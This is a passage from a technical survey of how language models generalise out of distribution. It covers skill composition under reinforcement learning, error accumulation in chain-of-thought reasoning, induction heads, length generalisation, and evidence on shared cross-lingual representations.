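Newer OMEGA scores are higher, but they come from small models and more lenient tests. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that 7-billion-parameter models solved 72% of exploratory problems and 56% to 60% of compositional ones, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. Of 100 transformative problems, the model could solve 42 before the extra training, and no version solved 34 of the others. A single transformative score therefore mixes problems that need no new strategy with problems far beyond the model's ability.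 In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), fine-tuning on varied solutions instead of similar ones raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 39.4% to 45.4%. However, the reinforcement learning that followed used problems from the groups meant to be out-of-distribution, so the test problems were no longer OOD.

Success on new combinations also depends on the subject. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) applied the same three tests to writing programs that simulate bouncing objects. After reinforcement learning, a model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined familiar features in new ways, such as a rotating box that also moves, compared with almost none before. Its success rate on problems with qualitatively new kinds of motion stayed near zero, as in OMEGA.

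### Practice in combining

He and colleagues tested whether practising the parts of a task teaches a model to combine them. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, to give [1, 2, 4, 3]. They trained another copy on sequences of operations, such as that insertion followed by deleting position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Both copies trained for the same number of steps.

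Training on single operations improved performance on them but did not reliably help with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The gap widened when the sequences mixed insertions with deletions, and was widest on tasks that required combining separate branches of a calculation. On those tasks, the copy trained on single operations performed them almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the whole task soon fell to near zero as the problems grew, which means that, in the notation above, it had learned $f$ but not $\psi$.

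Other experiments suggest that a few examples of combining skills help models considerably with longer combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a model on problems with three to five parts if its earlier fine-tuning had included two-part problems. Without them, the model did not improve, even though it had the individual skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of maths problems, in which the answer to the first became a number in the second, and tested them on chains of three. The training raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

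The evidence is mixed. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had, and *Select and Improve* does not resolve this disagreement. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions the model sometimes finds, even if only by luck. A model that never solves a combined problem gets no useful reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found that models fine-tuned to imitate given answers tended to overfit the combinations common in training. Rewarding only the final result worked better on new combinations.

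Some combinations are harder than others of the same length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned balanced expressions such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ before deeply nested ones, and generalised to larger sets of numbers and to expression shapes absent from training. They remained unreliable on expressions nested to the right, such as $a-(b\times(c+d))$, a weakness that a test varying only length would miss.

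### One step used many times

A chain of thought is a simple way to combine skills, because the model writes down each result and reads it as input to the next step. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) analyses a model that is trained only on single steps and must solve tasks of $T$ steps. The model uses the same single-step predictor at every step.

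Suppose that each step consists of $k$ tokens and the model always writes the token it considers most likely. If it writes a wrong token, the right one had a probability of at most one half, so the penalty on that token was at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. The step's average penalty per token was then at least $0.69/k$. The probability of a mistake in step $i$ is therefore at most $k/\log 2$ times the average penalty $R_i$ for that step. Until the first mistake, the model's chain is identical to the correct one, so it is enough to measure $R_i$ on correct chains. Adding up the steps gives

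$$\Pr(\text{wrong final answer})\le\frac{k}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_i.$$

With 10 tokens per step, an average penalty of 0.001 and 20 steps, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 29%. Liang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form on the final answer's penalty. The whole task may be OOD, but each $R_i$ is an in-distribution risk that we can estimate from examples of single steps.

Using one predictor throughout also makes better use of the data. With $n$ examples of each of $T$ kinds of step, the predictor has $nT$ examples in all. Leaving out constants and the complexity of the model, the estimate of its average risk per step is off by about $1/\sqrt{nT}$. The error in the sum over all steps is $T$ times larger:

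$$T\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}=\sqrt{\frac{T}{n}}.$$

For 25 steps and 10,000 examples of each, this estimation term is 0.05. Analysing the steps separately would give $T/\sqrt n$, or 0.25.

The slow growth of this term does not mean that errors grow slowly. It measures only the uncertainty that comes from having limited data. If even the best available predictor makes a mistake with probability $p$ at each step, and a mistake always ruins the answer, the chance of failure is

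$$1-(1-p)^T.$$

If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is 10% after 10 steps, 39% after 50 and 63% after 100. To finish 100 steps correctly nine times out of ten, it must make mistakes on only about one step in a thousand. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which errors build up in exactly this way, so no general argument can rule out the build-up. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. A model that checks its work may do better, but one whose mistakes lead to unfamiliar inputs may do worse.

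They tested the theory on Atom-Task, in which a model applies operations such as reversing, duplicating or rotating to a row of Greek letters. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on data containing about 5,000 steps in total, divided into chains of different lengths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training chains | 3 steps, chain of thought | 9 steps, chain of thought | 3 steps, answer only | 9 steps, answer only |
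|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 91.8 | 22.3 | 10.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 steps | 99.3 | 79.3 | 75.9 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100.0 | 90.4 | 51.0 | 5.7 |

Writing the steps down helps a great deal, but mistakes build up faster than they would if they were independent. The model trained on single steps got 91.8% of three-step chains right, so with independent mistakes it should get about $0.918^3$, or 77%, of nine-step chains right. It got 22%. For the model trained on three-step chains, the prediction is 98% and the result was 79%. The error rate per step must have risen in longer chains, probably because the steps looked less like those in training. The theory allows for this with an extra term that measures how far the training steps differ from the steps in the target task.

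In another experiment, the researchers left one operation out of all the multi-step training chains but kept examples of it on its own. This resembles Lake and Baroni's test with "jump", except that the model had extensive pretraining and wrote out its steps. The model solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step chains, depending on the missing operation. Together with He and colleagues' result, this suggests that a model needs some practice at passing results along a chain, but can then include an operation it has only practised alone. Each written step has to contain everything the next one needs. When the researchers removed the list of remaining operations and the current input from the steps, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%.

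Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 30,000 solved maths problems and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. When the training data included chains of thought, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters rose from 2.5% to 39%, and Qwen2.5 with 3 billion rose from 64% to 79%. When trained on answers alone, Llama 2 rose only to 8% and Qwen2.5 fell to 19%. Choosing training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer barely changed the results. This is weak evidence about OOD inputs, since the training collection is partly based on GSM8K.

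The paper's example is a model that has learned to translate from English to French and from French to German, and translates from English to German in two steps. A model could similarly solve a French maths problem by first translating it into English. Each step would be familiar if the model had learned to translate, but French stories alone contain no translations, so the model would need other training data to learn this.

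### How two layers form one rule

Composition can also happen inside a network, before it produces any text. Each layer of a Transformer contains several attention heads. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds information from the heavily weighted positions to the current position's representation. The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which positions the head reads from, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information it adds.

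Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, studied how two such heads learn to copy. Suppose that a text contains "owl tin red", continues with other words, and then ends with "owl tin". A network that has learned to copy predicts "red" as follows:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head reads the word before each position. At "red" it adds information about "tin" to the representation.
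2. In a later layer, an induction head works at the final "tin". It gives most weight to the position that carries information about a preceding "tin", which is the position of "red".
3. The induction head copies "red" from that position, and it becomes the prediction.

Let $x$ represent the current word and $y$ the word before some earlier position. The induction head's attention score for that position depends on $x^\top W_{QK}W_{OV}\,y$. If $W_{QK}W_{OV}$ is roughly a multiple of the identity matrix, this expression is roughly proportional to $x^\top y$, which is largest when the two words match. The rule therefore works for any repeated word, including one that never appeared in a repeated passage during training.

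For this to work, the later head has to read the information where the earlier head wrote it. A representation has many dimensions, but each head mainly uses a subspace spanned by a few directions. Ideally, the earlier head's output subspace is the same as the later head's input subspace. Song and colleagues call this a bridge.

They trained small Transformers on random sequences containing repeated passages of 10 to 19 tokens, then tested them on passages of 25 tokens with different token frequencies. A network with two attention layers at first learned only which tokens were common. After about 2,000 training steps, it suddenly began to copy on both familiar and OOD sequences, and the two subspaces aligned at the same moment. A network with one attention layer never learned to copy. When the repeated passages in the training data came from a pool of fewer than 740, the networks did not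 learn the general rule within 20,000 steps, and some memorised the passages instead.

To test whether large language models depend on the same mechanism, the researchers disabled 50 induction heads in each of several models. The models still did well when asked to sort objects into categories such as "sport" and "plant". When arbitrary symbols replaced the category names, disabling the induction heads lowered accuracy much more than disabling 50 random heads. The models could probably rely on memorised facts when the names were familiar, but they had to work out what the symbols meant from the prompt.

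Removing the bridge itself had a similar effect. When Song and colleagues stopped the reading matrices in a quarter of all attention heads from using the shared subspace, accuracy at copying fell sharply. When they instead restricted those heads to that subspace, which in most models was one twentieth of the dimensions, accuracy fell only slightly.

Disabling 250 induction heads reduced Llama 2 70B's accuracy on GSM8K from 59% to 1%, while disabling 250 random heads reduced it only to 50%. Llama 3 70B's accuracy hardly changed until the researchers had disabled more than 150 induction heads. Song and colleagues suggest that chains of thought depend on induction heads because each step copies earlier results. If so, copying would be part of $\psi$, but these experiments do not show how a model learns the arithmetic or chooses a strategy.

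### Longer inputs and short programs

In another early example of failure, small Transformers trained on sums of a fixed length usually solved new sums of that length but not longer ones. Their errors were often systematic, because they treated a longer sum as equivalent to a shorter one and gave the shorter sum's answer. Later changes to how networks represent numbers helped greatly. In 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues labelled each digit with its place in its number, and networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits then reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums.

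In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed a general explanation of when Transformers extend to longer inputs. They used a restricted version of RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to operations that a Transformer can easily perform. They conjectured that a Transformer tends to extend to longer inputs if a short program in this language solves the task at every length. This is a version of simplicity bias in which a solution counts as simple if the network's own operations can express it briefly.

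Copying is a good test of the conjecture. If all the symbols in a text are different, a short program can find the previous occurrence of the current symbol and output the one after it, as an induction head does. If symbols repeat, this program has no way to select the right occurrence. In the experiments, Transformers generalised to longer texts when all the symbols were different, but not when symbols repeated. They also failed on longer inputs when they had to distinguish odd from even, a task for which no short program is known in this language. This may explain why the Transformer had trouble with even numbers of $a$'s in Mészáros and colleagues' experiments.

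The conjecture also suggested how to make networks better at addition. In 999 + 1, the first digit of the answer depends on every digit to its right, so a network that writes the answer from left to right has to work out all the carries first. Writing the digits in reverse order and marking which ones belong together allows a much shorter program. With these changes, the networks did better on longer sums.

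In 2024 Xinting Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner extends to longer inputs for a large family of such tasks, and their theory correctly predicted where small Transformers succeeded and failed. It is one of the few theories of OOD generalisation to have made predictions before the test. But the theory applies most clearly to tasks for which researchers can write the program themselves, and failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. A large language model can also avoid the problem of longer inputs by writing intermediate steps or using a calculator.

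### A rule or statistics about words

A short general program does not help if the network learns something else that also fits the training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested what makes networks learn the rule instead. In their task, a prompt contains one example of a pattern, ABA or ABB, followed by two new tokens, and the network must add a third that follows the same pattern. After "owl tin tin, red cup", it should add "cup", because the example follows ABB.

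The researchers looked for a representation of the rule that did not depend on the particular tokens. For each pattern, they averaged the network's internal activity at the third token of the example over many prompts. They then took a new ABA prompt and replaced the average for ABA with the average for ABB, leaving the tokens unchanged. If the network has a general representation of the pattern, its answer should switch to the ABB answer. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer switches.

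When the networks first became accurate, the flip rate was 0% for those trained with 50 different tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. More varied training therefore encouraged general representations, even when less varied training also produced accurate networks. Some networks trained on few tokens developed these representations with further training, long after becoming accurate, which resembles grokking.

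A network can achieve high accuracy by using a shortcut instead of learning the rule. Li and Webb restricted some tokens to the A role during training and others to the B role. When every token was restricted this way, a network could identify the pattern by checking which group the third token belonged to, without comparing it with the first two. The networks were almost perfect on new prompts of the same kind. The researchers then swapped the two groups, so that a network relying on them would choose the wrong pattern, while one that compared tokens would still be right. Networks trained with 100 tokens and two rules failed this reversed test, but those trained with larger vocabularies passed, even when every token had appeared in only one role during training.

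Description length may explain this. Recording which of two groups each token belongs to takes about 100 bits for 100 tokens and 10,000 bits for 10,000, while the rule for comparing tokens hardly gets longer. A large vocabulary would therefore make the shortcut longer to describe than the rule. Li and Webb did not measure these lengths, but their results fit the pattern.

A network with no attention also reached a flip rate of 100% when trained with 10,000 tokens, though it needed about twice as many training steps as a Transformer to become fully accurate. This similarity does not contradict Mészáros and colleagues' finding that different designs behave differently after the same training, because their test left more room for a network's design to affect the results. Their prompts broke a rule that every training text followed, while Li and Webb's reversed test kept the rule and changed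 only the tokens' roles.

Li and Webb's networks reproduced only part of the mechanism that earlier work had found in large language models. They formed similar representations of the pattern in the example but applied it to the new tokens differently. It is also unclear whether variety has the same effect in large models, whose training mixes many tasks and continues through several stages.

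## Shared internal representations

Li and Webb's networks could continue a pattern with new tokens because they represented the pattern separately from the tokens. A network might similarly represent a question separately from its language. If it turned "sept fois huit" and "seven times eight" into the same list of numbers at some layer, the later layers would process both questions in the same way. Under the principle of shared representations, a skill that a model learns in one context also works in other contexts where it encodes the same content in the same way.

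To make this precise, divide the model into a representation $\Phi$ and the remaining layers $w$, as in invariant risk minimisation. Suppose that moving the representation by a distance $d$ never changes the output by more than $Ld$. For a French question $x_{\text{fr}}$ and its English translation $x_{\text{en}}$, we then have

$$\|w(\Phi(x_{\text{fr}}))-w(\Phi(x_{\text{en}}))\|\le L\,\|\Phi(x_{\text{fr}})-\Phi(x_{\text{en}})\|.$$

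If the right-hand side is close to zero, a model that answers the English question correctly also answers the French one, even though its training data contained no French maths. But the right-hand side is rarely that small, because a model that has to reply in French must encode the language somewhere, so the representations of the two questions differ at least in that respect. This difference may have no effect on the arithmetic in the later layers, as in model $f$, or it may affect it, as in model $g$.

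### What sharing can mean

When researchers report that two languages share representations in a model, they may mean that the representations are similar, that a fixed rule maps one set onto the other, or that the model can use one in place of the other. These claims differ in the same way for two maps of a city, one with north at the top and the other with east. The maps are similar because the distances between landmarks agree, and a quarter turn aligns them. But one cannot replace the other without that turn, because a driver who reads the second map as if north were at the top will get lost.

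The term "alignment" is similarly ambiguous in research on cross-lingual transfer, where a model uses in one language something it learned in another. The survey *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2024) gives two criteria for alignment between languages. The first is that words or sentences with similar meanings have more similar representations than those with different meanings. The second is that a classifier trained on representations from one language recognises the relevant patterns in another. Ordinary pretraining does not guarantee that a model will meet either criterion.

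### The convergence hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave a reason to expect different networks to learn similar representations. They regard images and texts as different projections of one underlying reality. They conjecture that networks trained on either kind of data converge on a shared statistical model of that reality as the networks grow and their data and tasks become more varied. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

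If the conjecture also holds for languages, a network trained only on English and another trained only on French should arrange meanings in similar ways. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Goldfish models, small language models each trained on a single language. The models for nine languages had the same 125-million-parameter design but shared no vocabulary, parameters or training text. The researchers gave pairs of models the same sentences in translation and compared the resulting representations.

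Two models' lists of numbers are not directly comparable, because the tenth number in one list need not have anything to do with the tenth number in the other. The researchers therefore used a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares relations between sentences. For every pair of sentences $i$ and $j$, let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of the English model's two representations after subtracting the average representation. Let $L_{ij}$ be the same quantity for the French model. Then

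$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if the two tables of dot products are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating all of one model's representations together doesn't change the dot products between them, so a difference in orientation, like that between the two city maps, does not affect the CKA score.

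At the last layer, matching translations scored 0.78 on average across all 36 pairs of languages. Shuffling the sentences on one side, so that none was paired with its translation, lowered the score to 0.17. Since both comparisons used the same models and sentences, the difference must come from the match in meaning. Pairs of languages with similar grammar scored higher, with 0.81 for English and French compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Scores also rose with the amount of training text. Five larger models from different research groups, with about a billion parameters each, averaged 0.71 for matching sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

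Stray foreign text in the training data could have produced some of this similarity. The researchers checked 5,000 lines from each of the nine collections and found that at most 0.1% of the lines were stray English. In the largest collections, this amounts to about one megabyte of text.

### From similarity to use

CKA shows that two arrangements resemble each other without giving a rule for converting one into the other. Zhou and colleagues looked for the simplest such rule, a single rotation (possibly with a reflection) that applies to every sentence. If the rows of $X$ are the English model's representations and the rows of $Y$ are the French model's representations of the translations, the best rotation is

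$$W^{*}=\arg\min_{W^\top W=I}\|XW-Y\|^2 .$$

A rotation does not change lengths, so minimising this distance is the same as maximising $\mathrm{tr}(W^\top X^\top Y)$, which measures how well the rotated English representations line up with the French ones. The singular value decomposition $X^\top Y=U\Sigma V^\top$ gives the solution $W^*=UV^\top$.

The researchers fitted a rotation for each pair of languages on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. They rotated the representation of a sentence in one language and looked for the nearest representation in the other. At the last layer, the nearest representation was that of the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. More flexible mappings came closer to the target on average but found the correct translation less often, 81% of the time. The researchers suggest that this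 is because the more flexible mappings distort the angles between representations.

The agreement is far from exact. At a middle layer where the rotation matched up to 98% of translations, the remaining error was 79% to 93% as large as the target representations. Most of this error lay in directions that the target model hardly uses. The two models agree much better on which sentences are close in meaning than on exact positions.

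To find out whether a model could use the rotated representations, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity while it runs and measures the effect on its output. They ran the English model on "The capital of France is" and saved its representation of "France" at every layer. They then ran the German model on the same kind of sentence about another country and, from a chosen layer onwards, replaced its representation of that country with the rotated English representation of "France". If the German model can use the replacement, "Paris" should become more likely.

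With 870 pairs of countries for each target language, the replacement made the intended capital more likely in 66% to 85% of cases across French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Replacements from the target model itself, which need no rotation, succeeded in 76% to 98% of cases, and random replacements succeeded in about 50%. Unrotated English representations did worse than random ones.

This is good evidence that the rotation carries usable content, because the researchers fitted it on whole sentences and then applied it to single words in a different task. But the criterion for success is lenient, since a capital whose probability rises from 1% to 2% counts even if another capital remains far more likely. For each target language, the researchers also chose the layer at which the replacement began to give the clearest results. With a fixed layer, the rotation still beat random replacements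 on all seven kinds of fact they tried between English and German, although three of the sets were too small to be conclusive.

The experiment shows that separately trained models can arrive at similar arrangements, but people had to supply thousands of translated sentences to fit the rotation that lined them up. In Barak's example, nobody supplies a rotation between the model's French and English representations, so the model would have to learn both in the same orientation or learn the conversion itself.

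### The dispute over convergence

Other researchers question how much of the reported convergence is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two ways similarity scores can mislead. The score expected by chance depends on how many numbers each representation contains, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which can raise the best score found. After correcting for both, the paper found little evidence that the overall arrangement of items converges across networks, although networks still agreed on which items are nearest neighbours. It calls this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports that networks agreed on which items are neighbours, but did not agree in the same way on the distances between them.

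Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove the evidence for overall convergence when applied to the best score over many layers. They conclude that overall convergence remains an open question.

Neither problem explains the gap between 0.78 and 0.17, because Zhou and colleagues compared the same layer of the same models in both conditions. The dispute matters more for predictions about larger models, because if only neighbourhoods converge, increasing model size alone may never make representations interchangeable.

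### What keeps two languages apart

A single model that learns two languages can store the same fact twice. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, studied when this happens by training many small Transformers, typically with about two million parameters, on invented biographies. Each fact gave the city or year of a person's birth or death. The researchers divided their sentence templates into two sets, which served as two languages that shared no words except names, cities and years. Some facts appeared in both languages during training, while others appeared in only one and were tested in the other.

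The models answered over 99% of questions correctly in the language in which they had learned the fact. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training data. One model got all the years right in the other language but not all the cities.

To see what distinguished the models, the researchers compared representations just before the model had to name the city or year. Let $X$ be the representations of sentences that express a fact in one language and $Y$ those that express it in the other. The language unification score is

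$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\operatorname{sim}(X,Y)}{\operatorname{sim}(X,X)}\right],$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ is the average cosine similarity (1 for representations that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones). A score near 1 means that a fact looks almost the same in both languages. Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language.

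How well a model transferred between languages depended on an early phase of training. Models that later transferred badly went through a period when sentences in the same language had similar representations, whatever fact they expressed. This grouping by language did not occur in models that transferred well. The score from this early phase predicted how well the finished model would transfer, and computing it required only training examples. For choosing among 110 runs, it worked as well as a small test set of questions in the other language.

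Blum and colleagues traced the separation to two properties of the data. A language is informative if knowing it helps the model predict the content. Greek texts, for instance, mention Athens more often than Spanish texts do, so the language helps a model guess a birthplace before it has learned anything about the person. A language is extractable if it is easy to recognise, as Greek is from its alphabet. When both hold, a model learns to rely on the language early, and its representations separate. Traces of this shortcut remain after the model has learned the facts.

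They tested this explanation by changing one property at a time. To make language less informative, they added new facts until each city and year was equally common in both languages. In a comparison set, they added the same facts to whichever language already mentioned that city or year more often. Accuracy in the other language was higher with the balanced data, even though the number of facts that appeared in both languages was no higher. To make language less extractable, they had the models read single letters instead of whole words, which also improved transfer. Putting one language in capitals made the language easy to recognise again and undid part of the gain. Ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not help.

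These changes to the data provide stronger evidence than the correlation, but the setting leaves out much of what makes languages differ. The two languages spelled names, cities and years identically, so the models never had to learn that two words mean the same thing. Each question also required recalling only one fact, with no reasoning.

Barak's example looks unfavourable on this account. All the French training texts are stories, so the language is very informative, since a model that recognises French can rule out a maths solution. French is also fairly easy to recognise. Whether this would separate the representations of numbers depends, again, on how often the French stories mention numbers and whether they use them as English texts do.

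### Why the match can remain undetermined

If two languages have no words in common and the data contain no translations, a model can match their words only by using the relations between words within each language. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, studied when those relations are enough. They trained small Transformers on arithmetic modulo 113 in two languages, each with its own symbols for the numbers 0 to 112. The languages shared the rest of the network.

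Addition alone does not determine which symbols in two languages correspond. In arithmetic modulo 5, where numbers start again at 0 after 4, replacing every number by its double keeps every sum correct. For example, 1 + 3 = 4 becomes 2 + 1 = 3. Someone who knew only the sums in an unfamiliar language therefore could not tell whether a symbol meant 1 or 2.

In the researchers' networks, the parameters for numbers in a question are separate from those for numbers in an answer, so the two can be relabelled differently. Let $\sigma$ relabel the numbers in questions and $\tau$ those in answers. A relabelling keeps every sum correct if

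$$\tau(a+b)=\sigma(a)+\sigma(b)\quad\text{for all }a\text{ and }b.$$

The solutions are $\sigma(x)=kx+\delta$ and $\tau(x)=kx+2\delta$, because

$$(ka+\delta)+(kb+\delta)=k(a+b)+2\delta .$$

With 112 possible values of $k$ and 113 of $\delta$, there are 12,656 relabellings, including the one that changes nothing. These relabellings are the symmetry in the paper's title. For addition, they can move every answer, so no answer has a fixed identity.

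Other operations remove some of this freedom. In subtraction, the two copies of $\delta$ cancel, which leaves $\tau(x)=kx$. Zero then always stays zero, as equations such as $a-a=0$ require, but the other numbers can still change places. $\max(a,b)$, which returns the larger number, depends on the order of the numbers. The only relabelling that preserves this order leaves every number unchanged, so adding this operation determines the whole match.

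The researchers trained 20 networks for each combination of operations and measured the cosine similarity between representations of the same answer in the two languages. To test transfer, they trained a classifier in one language to recognise whether an answer was zero, then tested it in the other language without further training. They repeated this with the answer one. The transfer figures below are percentages of correct classifications, and guessing would score 50%.

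| Operations in training | Relabellings left | Answers fixed | Similarity of matching answers | Transfer for zero | Transfer for one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | none | 0.015 | 49.4 | 49.2 |
| Addition, taught twice | 12,656 | none | 0.003 | 49.0 | 54.5 |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | zero | −0.008 | 85.2 | 48.8 |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | zero | 0.039 | 80.8 | 52.1 |
| Addition and maximum | 1 | all | 0.843 | 77.8 | 77.2 |

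The average similarity obscures the effect of subtraction because it includes 112 numbers besides zero. For zero alone, the similarity was 0.907 after training on subtraction and 0.792 after training on addition and subtraction. Including a second copy of addition, which added training examples but no new relations, barely changed the results.

The networks trained only on addition also show that a broader measure of sharing can be misleading. Their answers in both languages varied along almost the same eight directions, with an overlap of 0.944, compared with 0.216 for networks trained independently. Removing the directions found in one language lowered accuracy in the other by 99 percentage points, so both languages depended on them. Within these directions, however, the vector for "seven" in one language was no closer to the vector for "seven" in the other than to the vector for any other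 number.

This is close to a small version of Barak's empty cell. The network learned about numbers in both languages but learned a new skill in only one. The relations available in training predicted where the skill would transfer but did not guarantee transfer, which reached only about 78% even when the relations determined every number.

Natural languages contain many more relations than addition and subtraction, so there may be fewer possible ways to match them. Before Transformers, researchers had found that word representations in separately trained models of two languages often differ by roughly a rotation. Zhou and colleagues cite work that used this to build bilingual dictionaries without any translations. Riemenschneider and Frank expect alignment to be less reliable for things that texts rarely mention and for languages with little text, because a model has less evidence about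 their relations.

### Evidence from large language models

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama 2, a family of language models whose training text was about 90% English. It used the logit lens, which converts the representations in earlier layers into next-token probabilities, as the model normally does only after its last layer. When Llama 2 was asked to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the first half of the layers gave no sensible word. The English word "flower" was most likely in the middle layers, and the Chinese word became most likely only in the last few.

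Wendler and colleagues preferred the interpretation that the middle layers represent concepts in a form common to all languages but closer to English words. The results could also mean that the model translates into English and back. The logit lens alone can't distinguish between these interpretations, because it expresses every representation as a word. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied the share of English in the training data and found that common circuits also form when no language dominates.

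Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports interventions on a more recent model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They divided its activity into features, which are components that respond to something recognisable, such as size or the French language. The three questions activated many of the same features for "small" and "opposite", while other features represented the language of the question.

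The researchers then swapped these features one group at a time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question used, even though the replacements came from an English question. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question, and replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. The model could therefore combine an operation, a word and a language taken from different sentences.

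This evidence has two limitations. Turning opposites into synonyms required making the new features about four times as strong as normal. Of 27 features in the multilingual parts of the circuits, 20 were active for all three questions, but only 10 were important enough to appear in the simplified circuits for all three. On longer translated texts, the languages shared the most features in the middle layers, and they shared more in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. English still had an advantage, because the shared features often had stronger connections to English output words.

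A feature can be active in many languages without mattering in all of them. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found more than 20 features in each of two Gemma models that were often active during translation, whatever the languages involved. Nearly all of these features had small or inconsistent effects when strengthened or removed. Across 23 language settings, only one feature in each model consistently improved translations when strengthened and worsened them when removed.

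If reasoning uses representations common to all languages, removing the language-specific part of a model's representations should leave reasoning intact and might even improve it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested interventions based on this idea, using the same maths problems in eleven languages. They estimated the directions in which a problem's representation moves when the problem is translated, then removed them. In all four models they studied, a newly trained classifier could still identify the language from what remained more than 99.7% of the time. Language is spread over many directions, so information about it remains available to later layers. A model can therefore represent a problem's content similarly in every language and still process some languages differently.

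In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, weakening the language directions in the middle layers and strengthening them near the output raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%, but reduced the share of replies in the language of the question from 99.8% to 80.6%. The best intervention for answers that were both correct and in the right language added only 1.6 percentage points, and the researchers had selected it on the same test. Giving the unmodified model worked examples in Chinese had a similar effect, with slightly higher accuracy and far fewer replies in the right language. The gain in accuracy is weak evidence that language had been interfering with a reasoning process shared across languages, because the model may have switched to a language in which it reasons better.

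### Alignment without transfer

Some experiments have found well-aligned representations without transfer. *mOthello* (2024) trained models on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, written in several artificial languages. Even when representations of the same position were highly aligned across languages, what a model learned in one language did not carry over to another. Both alignment and transfer appeared when the languages also shared a set of outputs during pretraining.

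Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, approached the question from the other side, by adding training that brings languages closer together. They used XLM-R, a multilingual model that represents text without generating it, and four pairs of languages. Better alignment did not reliably improve transfer, whether the task was to label parts of speech or to classify sentences. Part of the reason lies in the gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the parameters. If $g_A$ is the gradient for alignment and $g_T$ the gradient for the task, a small alignment step of size $\eta$ changes the task's loss by about

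$$-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_T .$$

The two gradients were often nearly perpendicular, which makes this product close to zero. Training for alignment then has almost no immediate effect on the task.

Defenders of the principle can point to *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023), which found a high correlation between alignment and transfer. Blum and colleagues also found that the two changed together when they altered the training data. But the arithmetic networks provide a better defence, because they show how both sets of results can be right. Those networks had a large overlap between languages in every condition, and transfer varied with the alignment of the numbers used in the task. A single alignment score for a whole model can miss this because it averages over content that the task needs and content that it doesn't.

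This reply defends the principle but makes it harder to test. If only the alignment that a task uses counts, researchers can explain any failure afterwards by saying that the wrong things were aligned. The principle yields a prediction only if someone specifies the relevant content in advance, as Riemenschneider and Frank could because they had designed the task. For a maths problem in French, that content would include the numbers, the operations and the wording that connects them.

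The model must also be able to express the result. In the networks trained on addition and maximum, matching answers had a similarity of 0.843. But when the researchers took a calculation in one language and had the network choose among the other's number symbols, it chose correctly only 12.5% of the time. A language model could work out that the box holds 56 eggs but fail to produce "cinquante-six".

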